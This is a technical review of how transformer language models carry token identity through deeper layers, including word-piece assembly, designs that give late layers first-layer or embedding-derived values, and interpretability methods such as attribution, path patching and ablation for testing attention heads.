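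Adam also weakens the effect of word frequency. Both Φ and B contain raw frequencies, so in the theory a common token writes a longer vector than a rare one with similar contexts. Kobayashi and colleagues found the opposite in trained BERT, where common words have shorter transformed vectors. This doesn't contradict the theory, because BERT has a different training task and uses layer normalisation, but the predicted lengths aren't a reliable guide to trained models. For Pythia, Im and colleagues scaled each row of the predicted matrices to the same length before comparing them.

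After step 128, the Pythia models increasingly depart from the averages that Adler and colleagues substitute for attention. This happens at about the same number of training tokens in all three sizes. At the start, a head's attention varies between token types by a factor of about 1.5, after adjusting for their frequency. By the end, the factor is more than 20. When the averages replace attention in the finished models, all three have similar losses, so most of the larger models' advantage comes from processing that depends on context.

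Some of the early similarity may also disappear. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes semantic geometry in next-token prediction as transient and contrasts it with neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the labels determine how the representations are arranged. In the extreme case, contexts with the same next word would have the same representation, and contexts with different next words would be equally far apart, however related the words are. Language models are less likely than classifiers to reach that state because natural text rarely has a single correct next word.

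## How long does token information last in deeper layers?

In the first attention layer, a token's value vector is a linear function of its embedding, apart from normalisation and, in models like GPT-2, the position vector. Later layers compute their value vectors from a residual stream that also contains context. Leaving out position vectors, the value vector at position j is then

v_j = ((e_j + c_j) / σ_j) W_V

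where c_j is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Part of c_j comes from other tokens, so a late head that attends to "cat" carries a mixture of "cat" and its context.

### How an embedding gets lost

The toy embedding of "cat" is (2, 1, 0). Suppose a late head reads coordinate 1 and the model uses RMSNorm. If earlier layers have added nothing, the head receives 1.55 in that coordinate. If they have added (0, 0, 6), the divisor is larger and the head receives only 0.54, although no layer has written to coordinate 1. A larger W_V could make up for this dilution.

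Changes to coordinate 1 itself are harder to correct for. If an earlier layer adds 1.5 to the token's 2, the head reads only the sum, 3.5, which doesn't show how much came from the token. If the layer adds −2 instead, the head reads the same value for "cat" as for "the".

Token information can remain after the embedding is lost, because c_j can contain the token's identity in another form, such as the copy that GPT-2 small's first MLP writes.

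### What happens to word pieces?

When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", information about the whole word is probably more useful in later layers than information about "appiness". Two papers from 2024 examine how models get from word fragments to whole words.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split ordinary single-token words into random pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with every row of the embedding matrix. In the middle layers, the closest row was usually the whole word's, with matches for more than 80% of words at layer 15 of 32 and for 93% in at least one layer. The stream at "ts" therefore came to resemble the embedding of "cats", a token that wasn't in the input.

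Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding row of their own. Kaplan and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the last piece of such words, inserted it into a prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. The model produced all the pieces correctly for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, but for 23% it failed with vectors from every layer.

Attention from the last piece of a split word to the earlier pieces is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%. MLP outputs match the whole word a few layers before the residual stream does. To test whether these outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" before the suffix and deleted the matching MLP outputs, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. They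 concluded that the MLPs retrieve words from an "inner lexicon".

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers, or probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single residual stream vector. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, accuracy tends to drop for both words. Other tokens showed no such drop. The pattern appeared in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the only two models in the study.

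The drop is less useful for detecting individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to score sequences in 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, this produced a list of roughly 1,800 sequences. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or named entities, but the list included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or named entities, although the list also contained longer expressions and pieces of code.

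"Erasure" is probably too strong a word. A linear probe can fail because the information has moved to other directions, and the repeated-word experiment suggests this often happens. In the same early layers of Llama 2 7B, the model can spell out most multi-token words from the last piece's vector alone. A vector that identifies "unhappiness" also determines its three pieces, even if a probe can no longer read them separately.

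Busigin and Pinter later measured the timing in twelve models. They took pairs of split words with the same last piece and copied the residual stream at the first piece from one run into the other, one layer at a time. The copy stops having an effect once the last piece has received the information it uses from the first. In models with rotary position encoding, this happens by layer 1 or 2, counting from 0. In models with learned position vectors, like those in GPT-2, it happens between layers 5 and 8. Busigin and Pinter suspect that rotary heads can pick out the previous position in a single step, but they haven't tested this.

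Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words are mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first. In a control experiment on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which don't need to be combined into a word, copying the attention output of layer 1 had about an eighth of the effect it had for split words.

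Busigin and Pinter also dispute the idea that the MLP looks words up in a lexicon. When they multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 1, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. This is weak evidence, because scaling the output after the MLP has computed it could have a smooth effect even if the MLP does use a lookup. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test. Their experiments also cover only words that are a single token in the vocabulary, so words that the tokenizer normally splits could work differently.

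### Giving later layers the first layer's values

The residual stream can replace a token's identity with more useful information, as it does with word pieces, but late layers might still benefit from having the original tokens as well. Several groups have tested this by training models with a shortcut from the embeddings to the value vectors in later layers.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, mix the first layer's values, V_1, into those of each later layer n:

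V_n = λ_1 V_1 + λ_2 X_n W_V(n)

X_n is the layer's usual input, and the weights λ_1 and λ_2 can be fixed or learned. The layer then applies its own attention pattern to the mixture. In an eight-layer model with 82 million parameters, this reduced the validation loss from 2.739 to 2.712 with equal fixed weights and to 2.705 with learned weights. A 468-million-parameter version needed 20% less training text to match the ordinary model, and the method also helped at 1.6 billion parameters.

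The benefit comes mostly from the last few layers. The learned weights on V_1 are largest there. With equal fixed weights, the best set of layers to connect to V_1 in the eight-layer model was 6 to 8, and adding layer 5 reduced the benefit.

The shortcut also has to go to the values. Similar shortcuts for queries and keys raised the loss slightly, to 2.742 and 2.746. Mixing the original embedding back into the whole stream with equal starting weights raised it to 2.781, although an extra connection whose weight started at zero lowered it to 2.722. Zhou and colleagues argue that adding raw token information to the stream disrupts the attention patterns, because queries and keys depend on the stream too. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) nevertheless extends this kind of mixing to all the attention projections, using a normalised mixture to keep it stable.

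In SVFormer, a more extreme design by Zhou and colleagues, every later layer uses the first layer's values and nothing else. If A_n is the layer's attention pattern, the averaged values are

U_n = A_n V_1

Including the output matrix, and ignoring normalisation, head h in layer n writes

Σ_j a_ij(n, h) e_j W_V(1, h) W_O(n, h)

This has the same form as the output of a first-layer head. A head therefore can't pass on an embedding that another head has moved, or anything an MLP has computed, such as a whole-word vector for "unhappiness". Context can still affect where the heads attend, and the MLPs still process each position.

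Despite this restriction, SVFormer performs almost as well as the standard model. On texts of 2,048 tokens, its loss was 2.774, compared with 2.739 for the standard model, and it would need about 12% more parameters to match that. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its loss was slightly lower than the standard model's, 2.749 against 2.753. But SVFormer learns faster only at first, and the standard model overtakes it later in training when texts are longer, so this small lead might not have lasted with more training.

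Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*, propose a compromise called SkipV1Former. From the second layer on, half of the heads use the corresponding heads' values from the first layer, and the other half compute their own:

V_n(h) = X_n W_V(n, h) for the first half of the heads

V_n(h) = V_1(h) for the rest

In GPT-2-style models with 125 to 550 million parameters, this gave a lower loss than standard attention and about the same loss as Value Residual Learning. Wu and colleagues suggest that early layers compress several tokens into one vector of limited size, and that the first layer's values restore the information lost. They prove a version of this for a two-layer model with simplified attention on a regression task, assuming that the first layer copies several tokens into one vector. The proof shows that the explanation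 is possible, but not that it describes what happens in language models.

The shortcut doesn't have to start from V_1. With value embeddings, a layer has a learned table E containing one value vector per vocabulary item. In the notation of Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, the value for token s_t at position t becomes

(1 − λ) v_t + λ E[s_t]

where v_t is the usual value. The table gives the layer the same vector for "cat" in every context, and the usual value supplies the context.

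### Do late values need any context?

All of these designs except SVFormer keep some context in the later values. He, Liu and colleagues tested whether the last layers need that context in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026). They trained variants of a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, giving each the same amount of compute, enough to train the standard model on about two billion tokens.

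The table gives the error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. A coefficient multiplies the values before attention averages them, and it's either fixed or learned separately for each layer.

| Source of the values | Layers changed | Coefficient | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (standard) | none | none | 0.854 |
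| Residual stream | last 4 | learned | 0.858 |
| First layer's values | all 12 | fixed | 0.872 |
| First layer's values | last 4 | fixed | 0.849 |
| First layer's values | last 4 | learned | 0.847 |
| Embedding times the layer's own W_V | every second | learned | 0.849 |
| Embedding times the layer's own W_V | last 4 | fixed | 0.847 |
| Embedding times the layer's own W_V | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |
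| Embedding and stream, both times W_V | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |

Copying the first layer's values into all twelve layers makes the model clearly worse, but copying them into only the last four makes it better than the standard model. The best result comes from feeding the embedding to each late layer's own value matrix, perhaps because each layer can then read a different part of it. Adding the residual stream to that input doesn't improve the result. The learned coefficient can't explain the gain, since giving the standard values one makes the model slightly worse.

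These differences are small, and He and colleagues give only one result per variant, so the exact order of the better variants is uncertain. The effect of depth is more convincing, partly because Zhou and colleagues had already found a similar effect. In their eight-layer model, replacing the values of layers 6 to 8 with the first layer's lowered the loss from 2.739 to 2.696, even though this removed three value matrices. He and colleagues overlook this result when they say that earlier models with only context-free values used them in every layer. They also say that SkipV1Former does worse than standard attention, but Wu and colleagues report that it does better.

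The learned coefficients point the same way. When the late layers could use both sources, the coefficient on the stream went towards zero in several layers, while the one on the embedding passed 10 in size in the last layer. The absolute size means little, because W_V can compensate for it. The comparison between the two sources is more informative. In the last row of the table, both go through the same matrix after normalisation, so the values are

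(γ_1 x_n + γ_2 x_0) W_V

where x_n is the normalised stream and x_0 the normalised embedding. A much larger γ_2 means that the values depend mainly on the original token.

When the stream was the only source, its coefficient also went to zero or below in some layers. A coefficient of zero switches off a layer's attention output, so late attention in this small model may have contributed little anyway. Training a model with no attention in its last four layers would show how much attention there helps.

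### Replacing the value matrix with a table

If a value depends only on the token, there's no need to compute it from the embedding each time. He and colleagues therefore replaced the value matrix in the last third of layers with a lookup table, a design they call Bank of Values. The value at position p is

v_p = γ E_v[i_p]

where i_p is the token's index in the vocabulary and γ a learned coefficient. Each layer has its own table. The model no longer has to store these layers' value vectors while it generates text, although the saving in memory exceeds the size of the tables only for texts longer than the vocabulary, or about 33,000 tokens here.

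They tested the design in a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters. The score in the table below is an average over 21 benchmarks, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero.

| Values in the last third of layers | Bits per byte | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| First layer's values | 0.718 | 0.242 |
| Embedding times the layer's own W_V | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| Lookup table | 0.714 | 0.272 |

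Here, removing context from the values in late layers hardly changes the result unless the model also gets a lookup table. He and colleagues say that computing values from the embedding is as expressive as looking them up, and suggest that the table does better partly because it needs less computation per token, which lets the model train on more text. But the model with the table sees only 2.4% more text than the standard model. Going from 8 to 100 billion tokens improved the standard model by 0.051, so 2.4% more text should improve it by about 0.001 at most.

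The table is also more expressive. The model has about 33,000 tokens but only 1,536 dimensions, so most embeddings are weighted sums of other embeddings. Multiplying by W_V preserves those sums, which restricts the values that the tokens can have. In a table, each row can be set independently, so "cat" and "dog" could have completely different values in a late layer even if their embeddings were nearly identical.

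The eight tables together contain about 400 million parameters, half as many as the whole standard model. The comparison holds computation equal but not parameter count, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters.

With 100 billion training tokens, the lookup version still did better, with 0.663 bits per byte against 0.671 and a score of 0.351 against 0.334. It did better on 16 of the 21 benchmarks, but individual benchmark results are less reliable. The lookup table lowered the CommonsenseQA score in the shorter run and raised it by 0.086 in the longer one, while the score on a set of law-school admission questions rose in the shorter run and fell in the longer one.

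He and colleagues also compared Bank of Values with a model that adds a lookup table to the standard values in every second layer. That model had slightly lower error (0.712) but a slightly lower benchmark score (0.268). The two designs change different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

Kang separately tested the use of tables in a 24-layer model with 336 million parameters. Using only a table for the values in every layer raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, another measure of prediction error, from 31.8 to 32.9. Adding a normalised table to the standard values lowered it to 29.9. Kang's own proposal, which adds the table to the keys and uses the sum as values, also lowered it to 29.9. These results support the finding that values need context in at least some layers, but Kang didn't try changing only the last third of the layers.

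Kang's design also helped models find a specific piece of information in a long text, a task where carrying exact tokens should matter. In a version with more parameters, the average score on texts of about 1,000 tokens rose from 83% to 97%. But the tables roughly tripled that model's parameter count, so Kang, too, can't separate the benefit of token information from the benefit of extra capacity.

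### Do standard models lose the token?

These experiments compare models trained in different ways, so an improvement from giving late layers fresh token information doesn't show that standard models have lost it by then. In a standard model, any token information that late heads need has to stay in the residual stream, so training can lead earlier layers to preserve it. In a model with a shortcut that supplies this information directly to late layers, earlier layers can use the space it would take up for something else. The shortcut could therefore help even if standard models preserve every token perfectly.

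Zhou and colleagues found that the value vectors in a standard model's later layers had low cosine similarity with those in the first layer. This is weak evidence that token information was lost, because each layer has its own value matrix. Two layers could carry exactly the same token information in vectors with a cosine similarity of zero.

In GPT-2 small, one can usually still identify the current token from the residual stream at layer 10 of 12, so most of the token information survives, at least in that model. A late head may have difficulty separating this information from everything else in the stream, because it also picks up any context that overlaps with the directions it reads. A value computed from the token embedding contains no such context.

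The shortcut's benefit seems to depend on attention moving the values between positions. Heads can also attend to their own position, so the shortcut might help by refreshing a position's information about its own token. But when Zhou and colleagues added V_1 directly at each position, without attention, the loss was 3.137, compared with 2.712 when the same values went through the layer's attention pattern. However, 3.137 is also far above the standard model's 2.739, which suggests that the direct addition disrupted something else as well.

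## How are these pathways tested, and where do the weights mislead?

Researchers usually study information transfer in an existing model by testing a claim about a single head, typically that it carries the identity of the previous token. The head must attend to the previous position and write different outputs for different tokens for this to be true. A later layer must also use the difference for it to matter.

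### Reading the weights

One test doesn't run the model at all. For a first-layer head in a model with position vectors, it has three steps:

1. Compute the position terms of the attention score, and check that the position one back scores highest.
2. Multiply every row of W_E by W_OV, and check that the results are different enough to tell tokens apart.
3. Multiply these results by matrices that might read them, such as an induction head's W_K or the unembedding.

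The toy head that reads coordinate 1 fails at step 2, because it writes the same vector for "cat" and "dog".

This test has the advantage of covering the whole vocabulary. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which studies language models that fill in masked tokens, illustrates an induction head's copying with 26 random tokens. Over the full vocabulary, only about one token in five gets the head's highest score when the head attends to it.

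In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested heads in later layers by replacing W_E with vectors from real runs. They took GPT-2 small's residual stream at 1,000 names after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's W_OV and the unembedding, and counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. Three heads they suspected of copying names scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Unlike an eigenvalue score, this measure uses vectors the model produces, but it still assumes that the head attends only to the name.

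A head's weights show what it would write if it attended to a token, but not how often it attends to that token in real text or whether any prediction depends on what it writes.

### Attribution with frozen attention

Attribution starts from one text and a feature that fires in it, such as "the previous token was 'cat'":

1. Run the model and store the attention patterns and normalisation divisors.
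2. Take the column vector r along which the feature reads the stream.
3. For each visible position j, compute Σ_h a_ij(h) (x_j / σ_j) W_OV(h) r, where h runs over the heads in one layer.

With the stored values held constant, the attention layer is linear, so the results for all positions add up to exactly what the layer contributes to the feature, apart from biases. If nearly all of that contribution comes from the previous position through one head, that head supplied the feature in this text.

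This doesn't yet show that the head carries the token's identity. In the toy text, all of coordinate 3 at "the" is attributed to "cat", but the same would be true of "dog" in its place. Showing that the head carries identity requires repeating the test with other tokens in that position and checking that the features change.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed this kind of attribution for their attention-output SAEs, which they trained on every layer of GPT-2 small and on one layer each of Gemma 2B and a two-layer model. The SAE's input, z, consists of the heads' averaged value vectors, placed end to end before the multiplication by W_O. Leaving out the bias, a feature's activation before the ReLU is

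z w = Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) v_j(h) w_h

where v_j(h) is a value vector and w_h is the part of the feature's encoder column w that belongs to head h. The formula contains W_V but not W_O, because the SAE reads the averages before W_O. The output matrix comes in when one traces the value vectors further back. A feature in an earlier attention layer reaches the stream through that layer's W_O, then passes through the later layer's W_V. The tracing can continue through several attention layers, but not through MLPs.

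The researchers inspected 30 active features per layer. In GPT-2 small they could interpret 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three layers, including the first. In Gemma 2B they could interpret 66%. These figures are rough because they depend on the researchers' own judgement and on small samples. Finding 60% of 30 features interpretable is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 77%. The first layer of GPT-2 small was also the easiest to reconstruct. An average of three active features undid 99% of the damage from deleting the layer's output.

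### Changing one path

Testing whether a prediction depends on what a head carries requires intervening. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. Zeros are risky because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages.

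Ablation removes everything a head does. Path patching is more precise, because it changes only what one component receives from another. Wang and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads, including induction heads that help to detect that "John" occurs twice. The induction heads should need a previous-token head to write at "went" that the token before it was "John".

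To look for that head, they used a second text with the same structure but three unrelated names:

1. Run the model on both texts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original text again with all heads held at their stored outputs, except the candidate head, which gets its output from the second text. The MLPs recompute theirs.
3. Save the keys that the induction heads would compute at "went" in this run.
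4. Run the original text once more with these keys inserted, and let everything after them respond.
5. Measure how far the score of "Mary" falls relative to that of "John".

Head 2 in layer 2 and head 11 in layer 4 had a clear effect. They also attended most strongly to the previous token in sequences of random tokens. Both texts have a name before "went", so the effect must come from the particular name. This is good evidence that the two heads carry the previous token's identity, though only for this task. Both heads come after the first layer, so they read residual streams that earlier layers have already changed.

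The circuit also moves information about a token other than its identity. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. Let p be 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Let t be the same for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. The score of "Mary" minus that of "John" is then approximately

2.31 p + 0.99 t

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences, but couldn't say exactly what it was.

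Kissane and colleagues answered this with their SAEs by deleting features from layer 5 one at a time, and found three that mattered. All three fire on repeated tokens and depend on whether the first occurrence came before or after "and". To check this without SAEs, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a text with different names and extra words before and between them. This preserved 93% of the score difference. When the text differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. The signal therefore mostly encodes the name's position relative to "and".

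Patching can also test where a head attends separately from what it writes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) replaces the attention pattern and the written vectors one at a time. In one setting, replacing only the vectors reproduced the effect much better than replacing only the pattern (match scores of 0.88 and 0.35). In another setting, both replacements had substantial effects.

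The choice of intervention can change which heads seem important. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) reports that corrupting the input to two heads in GPT-2 small made the model less likely to continue with a number, but path patching the same heads had no effect. A corrupted input can push later heads outside their normal range, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that a head was carrying the relevant information.

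### Strong weights, rare attention

A head's W_OV may preserve every token's identity, but this makes little difference if the head rarely attends to the previous token. The remedy is to look at how the head behaves on ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *HeadVis* and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier research identified an early head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two. The claim that the head attends to the previous token is therefore correct for some split words and years, but not for the head's behavior as a whole.

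Even the rule for years has a limit, since the head attends strongly only up to 1986, although the tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 this way. Luger and colleagues found the limit by trying different years in a fixed prompt, after neither the attention patterns nor attributions for single examples had revealed it.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that judging heads by attention alone misses those that transform what they attend to instead of copying it.

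### Heads that cancel or share a feature

Two of the heads identified by Wang and colleagues lower the score of the correct name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits heads' weight matrices into smaller components, traces the output of one of them mainly to components for names and female pronouns. Looking only at the copying heads would miss these reductions and overestimate how much attention raises the score of "Mary". Attribution avoids this error because it automatically adds up all the heads' contributions along the same direction, keeping their signs.

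Several heads might also write one feature together, so that it can't be seen in any single head's weights. Researchers call this attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it with "multitoken transcoders" in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic. These transcoders imitate an attention layer with a large set of features. Each feature is computed at the source position, moves according to its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and adds a vector at the destination.

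When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. In another test, a single SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. They considered these results significant evidence that features are spread across heads and layers. But they had chosen layers 4 and 10 because both contain clear induction heads, so part of the reduction in active features may come from the two layers copying the same token independently. Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 update, still suspect that attention superposition exists but say there is no confirmed example in a real language model.

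The 2025 update also examined how many dimensions of information a feature moves. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads moved them, and found a smooth range of group sizes, with no sign of a split between one-dimensional features for simple associations between tokens and many-dimensional features for copying. This is a problem for methods that give each feature a single output direction, because they split "the previous token was X" into a separate feature for each token, although one head may handle them all in the same way. Luger and colleagues see this limitation in attention-output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa. Lorsa, from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), replaces an attention layer with thousands of rarely active heads, each with a one-dimensional output.

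Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious replacement layer, made of many simple heads that learned their own attention patterns. Some of these heads performed induction or linked specific tokens, but the results were always messy, and the team couldn't solve the training problems. They now generally prefer multitoken transcoders to attention-output SAEs, although the SAEs are easier to train. The SAEs' features have no fixed link to particular heads and show only the receiving position.

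*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim et al., NeurIPS 2025) avoids the problem by leaving out attention. It links SAE features in the residual stream of one layer directly to those in the next, and averages each feature over all positions. In three image models, the resulting circuits recovered 94%, 85% and 82% of the score for the correct class, compared with about 30% for random circuits. This is a good result for explaining what the models recognise, but the method can't test a claim about the previous token because the averaging discards the positions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly explain what attention does.

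### Compensation after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads, the score difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. So a previous-token head may carry the token even if ablating it changes nothing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how often the rest of a model compensates when an attention head is ablated. They ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text and compared the change in the correct token's score with the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that score without passing through later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found this compensation for many heads in later layers. The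 amount varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes so large that the ablation improved the prediction.

Compensation occurs even for heads that have no attention layers or MLPs after them, because ablation also changes the final normalisation. Let L be the correct token's original score, ΔD the change in the head's direct effect, and S and S′ the divisors before and after. The score changes by

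(S/S′ − 1) L + (S/S′) ΔD

Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and normalisation amplifies everything that remains. For example, if L is 15, ΔD is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for 30% of compensation overall.

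On the task with "Mary" and "John", *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally lower the correct name's score. When the copying heads no longer write the name, these two heads attend to it less and so suppress it less.

Researchers can account for compensation by comparing a head's ablation effect with its direct effect, or by holding later components at their original outputs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second approach. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from copying a name, the researchers had to alter the input to between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

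### Why the head attended there

Attribution with frozen attention also doesn't explain the attention pattern. In that experiment, the prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Attribution shows that the model predicts "Sally" because heads attend to the earlier "Sally", but not why they attend there.

Kamath and colleagues therefore also split the attention score. They write the stream at both positions as a sum of SAE features and multiply out. With f for a feature's activation and d for its direction, the score is

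Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) d_a W_QK d_bᵀ / √d_head

plus terms for biases and the SAE's reconstruction error. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes.

At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the previous token, "Aunt", and turns an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. The attention scores come mainly from a first-name feature at "Sally" and a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names. These heads therefore seem to find the previous token partly by its content, not only by its position. The analysis leaves out position, so the relative importance of content and position is unknown.

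A head sometimes attends to a token for reasons that have little to do with the token itself. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at "a", and the later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Similarly, a previous-token head that attends to this "a" might carry information about Zambia as well as, or instead of, the identity of "a".

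*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for interactions between query and key features without training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all the other positions too. Treating the softmax denominator as constant avoids this problem only for heads that average over many tokens.

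Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild whole attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't improve the match. They suspect that one-dimensional features can't reproduce the patterns. Heads may also rely on competition between tokens. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Methods that examine one pair of positions at a time would miss this.
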